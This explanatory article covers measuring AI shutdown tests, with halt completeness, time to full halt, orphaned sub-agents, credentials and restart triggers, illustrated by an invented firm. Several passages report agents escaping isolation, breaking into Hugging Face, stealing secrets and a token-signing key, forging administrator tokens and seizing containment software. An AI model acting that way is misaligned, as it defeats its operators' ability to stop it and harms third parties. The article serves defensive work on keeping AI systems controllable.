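# Metrics for coverage and completeness of system-wide AI shutdown tests

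## What a system-wide AI shutdown test measures

In a system-wide AI shutdown test, an organisation orders all of its running AI work to stop and then checks whether it did. The organisation may be a laboratory that trains AI models or a business that rents them. The stop order is the command, or set of commands, meant to stop everything in scope. Checking the result is usually harder than giving the order, because AI work seldom runs in one program on one machine, and the people checking have to know where to look.

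A system-wide shutdown test counts tasks. A task is one piece of running AI work that can take further actions by itself, such as a training job or a program that starts every night and uses a model to sort the day's invoices.

### One request, followed through a deployment

The worked example from here on is an invented investment firm, and every fact and number about it is made up. One morning an analyst at the firm types a request for a report on another company's finances.

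The text goes to a large language model, a trained program that takes in text and produces text. A model alone cannot open a file or send an email. To do so, it needs two layers of software, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe for the Australian government in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in, while the scaffold gives the model access to tools such as web search or a memory store. Together, the model, harness and scaffold run a loop of planning, acting and observing, and Reid and colleagues call a system an agent only if it runs this loop. An agent, then, is a task in which an AI model acts through software tools. The analyst sees only one agent, in a window with a stop button.

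Stopping an agent can leave programs it launched still running, as Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation*. For example, if an agent launches a script that downloads share prices and a shutdown then ends the agent's loop, the script can keep running because it doesn't depend on the model.

The agent has probably also delegated work to other agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial report. An orchestrator agent sends one agent to find market news and company filings, has another extract revenue and income from the filings, passes the figures to a third that runs code to analyse trends, and merges the results. At the invented firm, the three helpers are sub-agents, meaning agents that another agent started. A sub-agent that keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped is called an orphan. Reid and colleagues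 list this as a known failure. Their main remedy is recursive shutdown, in which the orchestrator passes the stop signal down to everything it started. That works only if the orchestrator keeps running long enough to pass the signal on, so they also recommend time limits, after which an orphan shuts down by itself.

The sub-agent that reads filings has sixty to read and puts them in a queue, a list of work held in separate software from which worker programs take one item at a time. Stopping the sub-agent does not empty the queue, so a worker that restarts an hour later will take the next filing. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives a costlier hypothetical, in which an agent has already sent a payment instruction to another system and stopping the agent may not cancel it.

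The analyst also wanted the report refreshed every morning, so the agent created a scheduled job, an entry in a timetable that starts a program at a set hour. This job is not running when the stop order goes out, so a tester who checks only running programs will miss it, and the work will begin again at six the next morning. Lu describes a harder case, in which a program starts a new task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent would trigger that task, so somebody has to disable the program first. Saved instructions, shared memory and altered settings can also restart work.

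Each agent reads the invented firm's accounts by presenting a credential, which is a password, key or token that other systems accept as proof of permission. Stopping the agent does not cancel its credential, so an orphan or a script with a copy can still log in until the credential expires or somebody revokes it. If several agents share a credential, revoking it also cuts off access for unrelated work. Practitioners interviewed in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* recommend giving each agent its own identity, separate from that of the person who launched it, and credentials that expire automatically after a set time.

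The last component is the server that runs the model, a machine full of graphics chips with software called an inference engine. One engine can serve many jobs, and one job can use several models in different engines, as Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports of OpenAI's research systems. The server therefore keeps running after the analyst's agent stops, and any orphan can still get output from it. Switching the server off would cut off the orphan and every unrelated task on the same machine, but it would not affect the price script or the payment.

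A task should count as stopped only when it cannot act, has no queued work and no valid access, and nothing is set to restart it. A full halt means that every task in scope is stopped.

### Asking an agent to stop, and removing what it needs

Some stop orders are requests that an operator sends to the agent as a message, relying on the model to comply. Researchers have tested how agents respond to such requests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recorded conversation and classifies the agent's response, using six scenarios that range from a plain "stop now" to a notice of a scheduled shutdown. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) interrupts an agent after its first or second command in a harmless multi-step job and counts it as stopped only if it issues no further commands.

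These experiments are useful for learning how a model behaves under a stop request, but their results are weak evidence of whether a whole system will halt. An agent can obey the request perfectly and still leave behind a full queue and a live credential. Removing an agent's tools and access, along with everything it started, prevents it from doing anything further even if it ignores every request. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* makes much the same argument, that a convincing instruction to stop does little good if the AI can keep using its tools.

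The alternative is to remove something the task needs, such as model output, credentials or network access. OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November 2026, removes model output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job sends an identifier with every request for output. The inference engine checks the identifier with a central service and refuses the request if a person or monitoring system has terminated the job, so cutting off output does not depend on the job's own code. OpenAI says output ends at most 35 seconds after the instruction to terminate, and attributes the delay to a cache of earlier permissions.

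CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that even then the underlying research process may continue, only without new output from the model. Such a job has not yet stopped in the strict sense above, because a script it launched earlier could still be moving files. Lu's design for a coordinated shutdown is broader, with a controller that goes through records of what each agent started, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. A separate verifier, whose criteria and records the shutdown software cannot alter, then looks for anything that could continue or restart. A shutdown test is largely this verification step, carried out across a whole deployment.

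### Drills and emergencies

Homeland Security Newswire uses the term "stand-down drill" for a test, run while agents are working as a team, of whether an agent told to stand down can no longer reach any system and has stopped all activity. Timing starts at the stop order, after the decision to stop has been made, and the staff are probably at their desks.

Diario TI recounts that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolated environment and reached an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. They were unsure whether it should stop, and somebody ended it by hand two and a half hours later. By comparison, 35 seconds is less than half a percent of that delay. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*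 reports that OpenAI now requires responders to pause flagged activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A drill that starts with the stop order leaves out the time spent deciding whether to stop.

Drills also tend to run outside the live system, where they are safer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a maturity scale for companies running agents, and its fourth level calls for full drills in non-production environments. A copy of a live system contains only the schedules and credentials that someone remembered to copy. For both reasons, a drill's halt time is best read as a lower bound on the halt time in an emergency.

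### Five measures and an uncertain total

Two more terms come in here. The registry is the operator's own list of the tasks it believes are running, so a running task is either listed or unlisted. A sweep is a search for running tasks that uses some source other than the registry, such as network logs or cloud bills. The five measures are then:

- Time to full halt is the time from the stop order until every task in scope is stopped.
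- The known-stop fraction is the share of listed tasks that the testers have confirmed as stopped at a stated time.
- Residual activity is the computing, network or account activity that remains after the stop order.
- Discovery of unlisted tasks is the number of running tasks that sweeps find and the registry lacks.
- False stops are stops triggered without cause, together with work outside the intended scope that a justified stop halts anyway.

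The main difficulty in calculating the percentage of AI tasks stopped is that nobody is sure how many were running. The invented firm's registry lists 400 tasks. Ten minutes after the stop order, its testers have confirmed that 392 of them stopped, which gives a known-stop fraction of 98%. If the registry is complete, the true share is also 98%. But if 20 unlisted tasks were also running and the stop order reached none of them, the true share is 392 of 420, or 93%. With 100 such tasks, it is 392 of 500, or 78%. The testers would record the same 98% in all three cases.

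The invented firm wants to know its halt completeness, the share of tasks in scope, listed or not, that were stopped at a stated time. The known-stop fraction will probably be higher than this, because stop orders often work from the same records as the count, so a task missing from the registry is harder to stop as well as harder to see. Test coverage, the share of tasks in scope whose state the test checked, also depends on the unknown total number of tasks in scope. Time to full halt has the same problem, since nobody can time the end of a task they have not found. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says of AI in general, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." OpenAI does not rely solely on its own list. Diario TI reports that the company continuously searches for inference engines started outside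 Control Room.

### Why 2026, and whether a standard exists

The question became practical in 2026 because AI agents escaped containment. In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days after the company disclosed the break-in, a bill to require shutdown capability reached the US Congress. According to a security company's co-founder in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, four large developers had disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or testing by October. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

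As of early December 2026, no published standard appears to set a numerical target for any of the five measures in AI systems. The broadest evidence comes from *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of forty laws, technical standards and company frameworks for governing AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and none specifies what a safe halt requires. The EU's AI Act, for instance, calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but sets no time limit.

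More technical documents are no more precise. The myctrl.tools catalogue entry *AAT-29.13—Agent Kill Switch / User Control* requires that operators be able to "immediately halt or disable" an agent, but gives no figure. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) makes controllability one of its two main criteria, but uses it to sort systems into four quadrants. AWS expects companies to define their own recovery times for each kind of failure. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* states that kill switches have no overarching design standard.

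This doesn't prove that no target exists. The standards bodies ISO and IEEE also publish documents on controllability and fail-safe design that are not among Perez's forty, and one of them may contain a number. OpenAI's 35 seconds is one company's own figure for cutting off model output, which is only part of a full halt. For now, the invented firm's 98% has no outside pass mark to meet. An organisation has to choose its own thresholds, and it should write them down before the test, because a threshold chosen afterwards can be made to fit any result.

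The methods are better developed than the targets because older fields have faced parts of the same problem. Distributed computing has ways to detect when work spread over many machines has finished, with no messages still in transit. Functional safety, the engineering of protective systems for plants and machinery, sets time limits for reaching a safe state and has long counted false trips. Wildlife and census statisticians estimate the size of a population from the overlap between incomplete counts, and a tester with two sweeps and an unreliable registry faces roughly the same problem. Software testers plant known faults in a program to see how many an inspection catches. Shutdown testers can similarly start a harmless unlisted task, called a planted task, to see whether the stop order and the sweeps reach it.

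## Defining the scope, the unit of counting and what counts as stopped

Before giving the stop order, testers have to specify in writing which tasks it should reach, what counts as one task, and what evidence they will accept that a task has stopped. Each choice can change the result by tens of percentage points even if the same tasks stop.

From here on, the invented investment firm tests everything it runs. The 400 tasks in the earlier example came from one department's registry. The firm-wide registry lists 2,000 tasks at the moment of the stop order, and an unknown number of unlisted tasks are also running. All of these figures are made up. The testers save a copy of the registry at that moment because tasks might drop off the live version as they end, leaving no fixed total from which to calculate a percentage.

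### Drawing the boundary

The most capable AI systems run across several computers and services, so, as Axios notes, nobody can stop them by unplugging one machine. The invented firm's AI work runs in five kinds of place, and the firm's power to act differs in each.

| Place | What the invented firm has there | What the firm can do | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own servers | 1,200 listed tasks | End programs and inspect the machines | Yes |
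| Rented cloud | 650 listed tasks | Shut down its rented machines and read the cloud company's logs | Yes |
| Outside model provider | 150 listed tasks, mostly scheduled agents that staff set up on the provider's website | Delete the tasks and cancel its keys, but not inspect the provider's machines | Yes |
| Customers' copies | A portfolio assistant that 30 clients run on their own machines | Cancel licences and ask clients for confirmation | No |
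| Copies beyond reach | A copy of the assistant that a former client may have kept | Nothing | No |

For a company that develops AI models, copies beyond its reach would also include model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) that outsiders have downloaded or stolen.

The firm leaves out its clients' copies and the former client's copy because it cannot check them. This seems reasonable, and Lu makes the same concession about shutdowns during AI testing, which can only stop activity that the evaluators still control. But exclusions also give the firm an easy way to improve its score, since moving an awkward group of tasks outside the boundary removes them from the calculation. The remedy is to fix the boundary before the test and print the exclusions next to the result, with numbers where the firm has them. Readers should be able to see that "98% of tasks, excluding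 30 client installations" is a weaker claim than "98% of tasks".

A boundary also has to be one that the controls can enforce. Perez describes a case from June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everybody. The invented firm would have a similar problem if it wanted to stop only its trading agents and those agents shared a credential with the ones that answer customers' emails. It could still write "trading agents only" as the scope, but the email agents would stop too.

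### Why a halt in one place leaves other work running

Perez's paper is mainly about law, but its argument rests on the technical point that a model acts only through other software. People can therefore halt an agent by conventional means, such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever text the model produces. Perez discusses options at several points in the system, including revoking an agent's identity, narrowing its permissions or its access to tools, and using controls built into the computing hardware.

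Different parties control these sites. According to Perez, the developer of a model, the organisation deploying it and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop only part of an agentic system. Even at a single site, a lasting halt may need permissions that are split among several parties.

The invented firm's report-writing agent shows how this plays out:

- If the model provider closes the firm's account, the agent gets no more output, but the price script carries on.
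- If the cloud company switches off the rented machine, the agent and the script both end, but a scheduled agent on the model provider's platform will still start at six the next morning.
- If the firm revokes the credential for its accounting system, the agent can't read the accounts. It can still send emails, because it uses another credential for those.

Each halt removes something that one part of the work needs, and the remaining parts need something else.

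The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face raised the same problem across two organisations. Perez recounts that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but it could not have ordered the agents themselves to stop because it did not know whose they were. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

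So the written scope needs to list, for each place, who can act there and how the testers can reach that person at any hour. It should also state how each system confirms who is giving the order. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

Perez also has some evidence on how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Perez took about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. Two language models from rival laboratories independently classified each incident under fixed instructions, and Perez settled their disagreements by rules registered beforehand. Perez then removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 (80%), nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were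 private withdrawals, 58 were orders from government agencies, 41 were court orders and 34 were cut-offs by infrastructure providers. Only 32 (13%) came from a technical mechanism built into the system.

Perez then classified the 972 incidents without a stop by whether the system could have been stopped. In 340, somebody had a usable way to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. For agentic systems, technology was usually what was missing, in 30 of 35 cases.

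These numbers have several limitations. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. The large share of legal gaps depends on classifying harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal problems. Of the 30 agentic cases that lacked technology, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents, so they provide very little evidence about deployments like the invented firm's. The database also probably misses many successful stops, since quietly averted harms are less likely to make the news.

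The study also uses a much looser standard for a stop than a shutdown tester would. It counts Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, without requiring anyone to search for leftover queues or credentials. The 20% figure for incidents with a stop therefore doesn't measure how complete the halts were. It is mainly useful to testers as a reason to rehearse the decision and the phone calls along with the software, because people with authority did most of the stopping in these incidents.

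### Choosing what to count as one

Suppose ten analysts at the invented firm each ask for a company report. Each request starts six tasks: an orchestrator agent, three sub-agents, a script that downloads prices and a scheduled job for the next morning. The ten requests start sixty tasks in all. The script counts as a task because it can go on acting without the agent. Each agent and script runs as its own process, meaning a program that the operating system is currently running.

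After the stop order, nine tasks remain: two orphaned sub-agents from different requests, three price scripts and four scheduled jobs. They belong to five of the ten requests. The testers could report any of the following results.

| Unit of counting | Total | Stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session (an analyst's open window) | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Process | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Task | 60 | 51 | 85% |
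| Agent together with its sub-agents | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Whole job (a request and everything it started) | 10 | 5 | 50% |

All five figures are correct. The session count is nearly useless here, because work can continue after its window is closed. Counting processes leaves out the scheduled jobs, which have no process until morning. It also depends on how engineers packaged the software, so a hundred agents inside one process would count as one. Counting each agent together with its sub-agents leaves out scripts and schedules.

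The whole job is a stronger candidate for the unit of counting. A manager probably wants to know whether the work somebody asked for has ended, and OpenAI's Control Room also terminates research work job by job. But a job with only one forgotten schedule left counts the same as a job that is still running in full. Unlisted work is also hard to count by job, because a search may find a lone program or an unexplained network connection with nothing to show which job it belongs to.

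Tasks are therefore a better main unit, provided that testers record each task's job wherever they can, so that they can report both figures. They should also report the number of tasks left running, because a percentage of tasks is easy to inflate. If one of the ten orchestrators had started another 940 short-lived sub-agents and all of them had stopped, the result would have been 991 of 1,000, or 99%, with the same nine tasks still running.

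### A checklist for "stopped"

In a test, the strict definition of a stopped task becomes four things to confirm:

1. **No process.** None of its programs is running on any machine in scope.
2. **No pending work.** No queue holds an item that another program could pick up on its behalf.
3. **No valid access.** Every credential and open login that it used has ceased to work.
4. **No restart trigger.** No schedule, saved instruction, altered setting or watching program will start it again or start a substitute.

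If the testers can't check one of the four, the task's state is unknown, and they shouldn't count it as stopped.

Lu gives this kind of checking to the independent verifier. Checking whether a program is still running is much easier than doing the program's work, so a fairly simple verifier can check on a very capable agent. Lu wants the verifier to record what it checked, the evidence and anything unresolved, and to check again whenever the relevant configuration changes. In an emergency, the stop comes before the verification. Lu also notes that a pass confirms only the conditions checked.

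The absence of a restart trigger is probably the hardest condition to confirm. Lu describes a program that starts a new task when an agent's regular signal stops. If this program waits ten minutes before reacting at the invented firm, testers who inspect the agent five minutes after the stop order will find no process, an empty queue and a credential that no longer works. Five minutes later the new task starts, perhaps on another machine and with its own credential. Lu says the operator needs to disable the triggered task first and, if the service has to continue, have a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops. Testers therefore need to search the configuration for such programs before the drill, since a stop order that ends everything at once could set them off.

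The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on AI agents immediately, according to its interim advice, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates to 20 August 2026. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the NCSC says this may take more than ending the AI process. Organisations may also need controls that quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between agents and the models they use.

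Those cuts are good first steps because they can take effect before anyone has found every process, but by themselves they meet none of the four conditions. The agent's program may still be running, its queue may still be full and its credentials may still be valid, so it could resume as soon as somebody restores the connection. A network cut can also leave the agent connected to its model. At the strictest of the NCSC's four levels of network restriction, agents have no outside network access and use a locally hosted model, so blocking the outside connection has no effect and the operator has to cut the link to the model separately. Testers should record these tasks as cut off, with the time, and continue down the checklist.

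The NCSC's advice is more directly useful on access. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agency includes four kinds of access when considering the damage an agent could do: API keys (codes that let a program use a service), OAuth grants (permission to act on a user's behalf without the password), SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and sessions that are already logged in. A tester who checks only passwords would miss all four. Turner also describes a design in which a proxy, an intermediary program, adds the credential to each request so that the agent never sees it. This should make the check easier, since testers can disable access at the proxy and worry less about copies of the credential.

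### A pause, a payment and a saved file

Some operators prefer pausing to stopping. TechTarget distinguishes a hard stop, which ends an agent's programs and connections and revokes its keys, from a session quarantine, which suspends suspect work so that staff can fix the problem and resume it. A pause does less damage and may well be the right response to a minor fault. But a paused agent normally keeps its place in the work, and often its access, so it fails the checklist. The invented firm reports paused tasks on a separate line, but counts a task as still running if another agent can lift the pause.

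A payment instruction is harder to classify. Suppose an agent at the invented firm has told the bank to pay a supplier, and the firm then stops the agent. Lu points out that a shutdown cannot necessarily undo an effect that has already left the operator's control. Perez sets a stricter standard, under which a clean stop has to close off instructions already sent as well as work already scheduled. The boundary offers a workable rule for counting. If the instruction is still in the firm's own outgoing queue, it is pending work, and the task has not stopped. If the bank has accepted it, the agent can count as stopped, and the payment goes on a separate list of outside effects with the name of the person trying to recall it. This list matters a great deal at an investment firm. Perez describes an agent that sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Reversing completed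 trades is slow, costly and incomplete, so the owner could still be harmed even if the test gave a perfect score for halt completeness.

Deleting an agent's memory, instructions and logs just to pass the test would destroy evidence that investigators will want. A stored file cannot act, so an agent can count as stopped while its files are kept, as long as no running program can load them. Shared memory often doesn't meet this condition. Lu warns that if an agent has left instructions in a store that other agents read, those agents may already have started further work from them, and the shutdown may have to cover that work too. The invented firm therefore copies the files to read-only storage that no agent can reach and disables the originals. Somebody reviews the copies before anything is restarted from them.

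### Test coverage and halt completeness

Test coverage is the share of tasks that testers check, and halt completeness is the share that stop. If testers check every task and find half of them still running, coverage is 100% but halt completeness is 50%.

Coverage and halt completeness are easiest to confuse when coverage is partial. Suppose the testers look only at processes in the earlier example of sixty tasks from the ten analysts' requests. They check 50 of the 60 tasks, which is 83% coverage, and find that 45 have stopped. That is 90% of the tasks they checked, but halt completeness is measured over all 60. If all ten unchecked scheduled jobs are still active, halt completeness is 45 of 60, or 75%. If somebody has disabled all ten, it is 55 of 60, or 92%. The true figure in this example is 85%, but the testers have no way to know that.

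In general, let *N* be the number of tasks in scope, *C* the number checked and *S* the number of checked tasks that had stopped. If the checks themselves are accurate, halt completeness *H* lies in this range:

*S* / *N* ≤ *H* ≤ (*S* + *N* − *C*) / *N*

The width of the range is (*N* − *C*) / *N*, the share of tasks that the testers did not check. With 83% coverage, the range is 17 percentage points wide, however carefully the testers examined the tasks they checked.

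For the whole invented firm, *N* is 2,000 plus the unknown number of unlisted tasks. Suppose the testers check every listed task and find no unlisted ones. If 100 unlisted tasks are running, coverage is 2,000 of 2,100, or 95%. If 500 are running, it is 80%. A firm that has checked its whole registry can therefore claim 100% coverage only of its listed tasks. It can raise coverage of the whole firm by searching for unlisted tasks, but not by working more carefully on the registry's 2,000 entries. Statistical methods can estimate how many unlisted tasks the searches missed.

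## Measuring time to full halt

Time to full halt runs from the stop order until the last task in scope has stopped. In a real incident, the trouble starts before the order and the proof of a halt comes after it, so testers should record when each of six stages ends:

1. Detection ends when an alert reaches somebody who can respond.
2. Decision ends when that person concludes that the work should stop.
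3. Authorisation ends when somebody with the necessary permissions approves the stop.
4. Delivery ends when the order takes effect at a task.
5. Winding down ends when the task meets all four conditions for having stopped.
6. Confirmation ends when the testers have evidence of that.

Time to full halt includes the time the shutdown order takes to reach the slowest task and the time that task takes to wind down. The clock should start when the operator submits the order, because starting it when the first machine responds would leave out part of the delivery time.

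Authorisation is easy to overlook in a drill, where the person giving the order already has permission. Perez imagines an agent that lets an internet-connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child without an account. The child could decide within a second to stop the agent, but would never be authorised to do so.

### How long real halts have taken

OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has enough timestamps to separate most of the stages. The agents reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The alert that led OpenAI to stop them came at 12:03 on 19 July, so detection took eleven and a half days. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. The 5 hours and 34 minutes between the alert and that first stop cover both decision and authorisation. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine running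 the software meant to contain them.

A faster stop command would not have shortened either delay. OpenAI had received an earlier alert, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected agents scanning its internal network. The on-call staff traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

The end of the halt is harder to date. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work using the main model's family was shut down. It then found one more version of the model, with little traffic, and shut that down on 29 July. A measurement that ended on 23 July would have been six days too short. OpenAI also widened the scope during the halt, from one set of tests to a whole family of models, so the dates don't give a single time to full halt.

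OpenAI has since set targets for the early stages. Its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A response that meets both targets can therefore take up to an hour to pause the activity.

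This 30-minute rule is probably most useful because it settles what happens when nobody is sure, though it means pausing some harmless work. In the September 2026 escape, when staff were unsure, the run continued for two and a half hours, five times the limit. But the rule is an expectation, and OpenAI's report doesn't show how often staff meet it. It also leads to a pause rather than a full halt. OpenAI is building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page, and Axios reports that the company's eventual goal for severe problems is a fully autonomous shutdown.

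The best-known deadline for withdrawing a model is the 90 minutes that the US government reportedly gave Anthropic on 12 June 2026, before the order about foreign nationals. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source at Anthropic who said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and demanded that the company take down the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, also report a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) doesn't mention the deadline, but says the written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m.

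So two established outlets support the deadline, though both may have it from Anthropic's side. Neither suggests that Anthropic met it:

| Eastern time, 12 June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Government calls and sets the 90-minute deadline |
| 2:30 p.m. | Deadline passes |
| 5:21 p.m. | Written directive arrives |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud business posts its own notice |
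| About 10:00 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

The withdrawal took about nine hours from the call, or a little over four and a half hours from the directive. Anthropic spent part of that time disputing the government's reasons, so neither figure measures how fast it can switch off a model. The 8:50 time comes from IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notice whose timestamp appears to be in UTC.

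Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Amazon's notice, copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Anthropic therefore had to give the order a second time, to a partner that ran its own service. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 about two weeks later.

### The slowest task sets the time

The invented investment firm sends the stop order to the 2,000 listed tasks, and testers check all of them after 1, 10 and 60 minutes. The results are also invented.

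| Minutes after the stop order | Stopped | Still running | Share still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 1,700 | 300 | 15% |
| 10 | 1,970 | 30 | 1.5% |
| 60 | 1,998 | 2 | 0.1% |

A survival curve plots the share of tasks still running against time. The invented firm's curve starts at 100%, drops to 15% in the first minute and reaches 1.5% by the tenth. It then stays almost flat for 50 minutes and is still just above zero when the test ends. The last 30 tasks are nearly invisible on an ordinary scale but easy to see on a logarithmic scale, which gives every tenfold drop the same height.

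The system had not halted after an hour, although more than half of the tasks stopped within a minute and tasks ran for an average of at most 3.1 minutes during that hour. A manager could easily conclude from either figure that the system halts in a few minutes. One remaining task may be enough to restart the others or do the damage the stop was meant to prevent.

Large deployments also make a slow task very likely. If each of the 2,000 tasks independently has a 99.9% chance of stopping within ten minutes, the chance that all of them do is 0.999^2000, or about 14%. To have a 95% chance of a full halt in ten minutes, the firm would need each task to have about a 99.997% chance of stopping in time. Real tasks aren't independent, since those that share a queue or a credential tend to fail together. For any given reliability per task, this raises the chance of a full halt in time, but it also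 makes slow tasks tend to occur in groups.

The firm should report its time to full halt as "more than 60 minutes" rather than 60 minutes, because two tasks were still running when the test ended and could have run for any length of time after that. Statisticians call such a result censored, because the test ended before the event it was timing. Leaving out the two tasks and reporting the slowest time among the other 1,998 would be worse, since it removes the tasks that prevented the halt. Similarly, if the firm discards drills that ended with tasks still running, its average will cover only the drills that reached a full halt.

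### Counting task-minutes

Exposure is the total time that tasks kept running after the stop order, measured in task-minutes. For example, ten tasks that each ran for three more minutes make 30 task-minutes. Exposure shows how much work continued before the last task stopped, which the time of the last stop alone does not show.

The testers don't know exactly when each task stopped, only which check found it stopped. If they date each stop to that check, they get the largest possible exposure for the hour:

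- 1,700 tasks for 1 minute: 1,700 task-minutes
- 270 tasks for 10 minutes: 2,700 task-minutes
- 28 tasks for 60 minutes: 1,680 task-minutes
- 2 tasks still running after 60 minutes: 120 task-minutes

The total exposure is 6,200 task-minutes. The 30 tasks still running at the ten-minute check, 1.5% of all tasks, added up to 1,500 task-minutes after that check, or 24% of the total. If the two remaining tasks run for another day, they will add 2,880 more.

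Exposure is smallest if each task stopped just after the last check that found it running. That gives 0 for the first 1,700 tasks, 270 for the next 270, 280 for the next 28 and 120 for the last two, or 670 in all. The true figure is between 670 and 6,200. The firm can narrow this range by checking more often, especially between one and ten minutes, where the stopping times of 270 tasks are each uncertain by nine minutes.

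Task-minutes weight every task equally, which is a serious weakness at an investment firm, where a trading agent can lose more in ten seconds than an invoice sorter can in a week. tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, a personal blog post, recommends multiplying the delay by the rate at which each agent does damage. For example, an agent that makes 50 paid requests a second at five cents each costs $2.50 per second of delay. The invented firm could report exposure separately for its trading agents and set a shorter time limit for them.

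### What sets a limit on the delay

Many programs receive stop orders by polling, which means checking for new instructions at regular intervals. A program that polls every 60 seconds may take up to 60 seconds to receive the order, or 30 on average. But with 2,000 such programs polling at random moments, the last one to receive the order will almost certainly take nearly the full minute.

Delays along the command's route also add up. tianpan.co gives typical figures for a stop command sent as a change of settings: 0.2 seconds to reach the control service, up to 3 seconds to copy the change to other regions, up to 60 seconds in a cache, up to 60 seconds until the program polls, and perhaps 60 seconds more for a web client that polls separately. In the worst case, the command takes about three minutes to arrive. These figures are illustrative, but the delays can be added in the same way for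 any deployment whose steps can be listed. tianpan.co recommends writing the expected delay into the emergency instructions, so that staff know when to stop waiting and try another method.

Sending the shutdown order directly to each program can cut delivery time to a few seconds or less. Removing an agent by releasing new code takes minutes to tens of minutes, according to tianpan.co.

If the operator cannot revoke a credential, the longest wait is the time until it expires. That wait is short for credentials that last 15 minutes, but in July OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens that were valid for a year. They also stole the key that a software store used to sign its tokens. Agents in a separate test later recovered that key and made themselves a new administrator token. Once an agent can issue its own credentials, expiry dates no longer limit how long it keeps access, and the operator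 has to replace the signing key.

Clock error matters mostly for fast stops. If every machine at the invented firm keeps within two seconds of the correct time, the measured gap between an order logged on one machine and a stop logged on another can be off by up to four seconds. That is trivial in a 60-minute test, but it would be more than a tenth of OpenAI's 35-second figure for cutting off model output. A tester can avoid most of this error by timing the order and the checks on the same clock.

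### When tasks start new tasks

An agent may start sub-agents while the stop order is spreading, and those may start more. The number of running tasks may therefore rise during a shutdown, although so far we have assumed it could only fall.

Let *a* be the average rate at which each running task starts new ones, and *b* the rate at which the stop order ends each running task, both per minute. If *n* is the number of running tasks, then on average

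d*n*/d*t* = (*a* − *b*)*n*, so *n*(*t*) = *n*(0) × e^((*a* − *b*)*t*)

The number of running tasks grows whenever *a* exceeds *b*, even if the stop order works on every task it reaches. Suppose 100 tasks are running, each starts another every five minutes on average (*a* = 0.2), and the stop order ends each one after ten minutes on average (*b* = 0.1). After half an hour, about 5 of the original tasks are left, but about 2,000 tasks are running in total. Testers who check against a registry saved at the time of the order would see about 95% of the listed tasks stopped and a survival curve falling smoothly towards zero.

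If the firm had blocked new starts first, *a* would have been zero and only the 5 would have remained. A stop order should therefore begin by removing the ability to start tasks, and testers should count all running tasks at every check.

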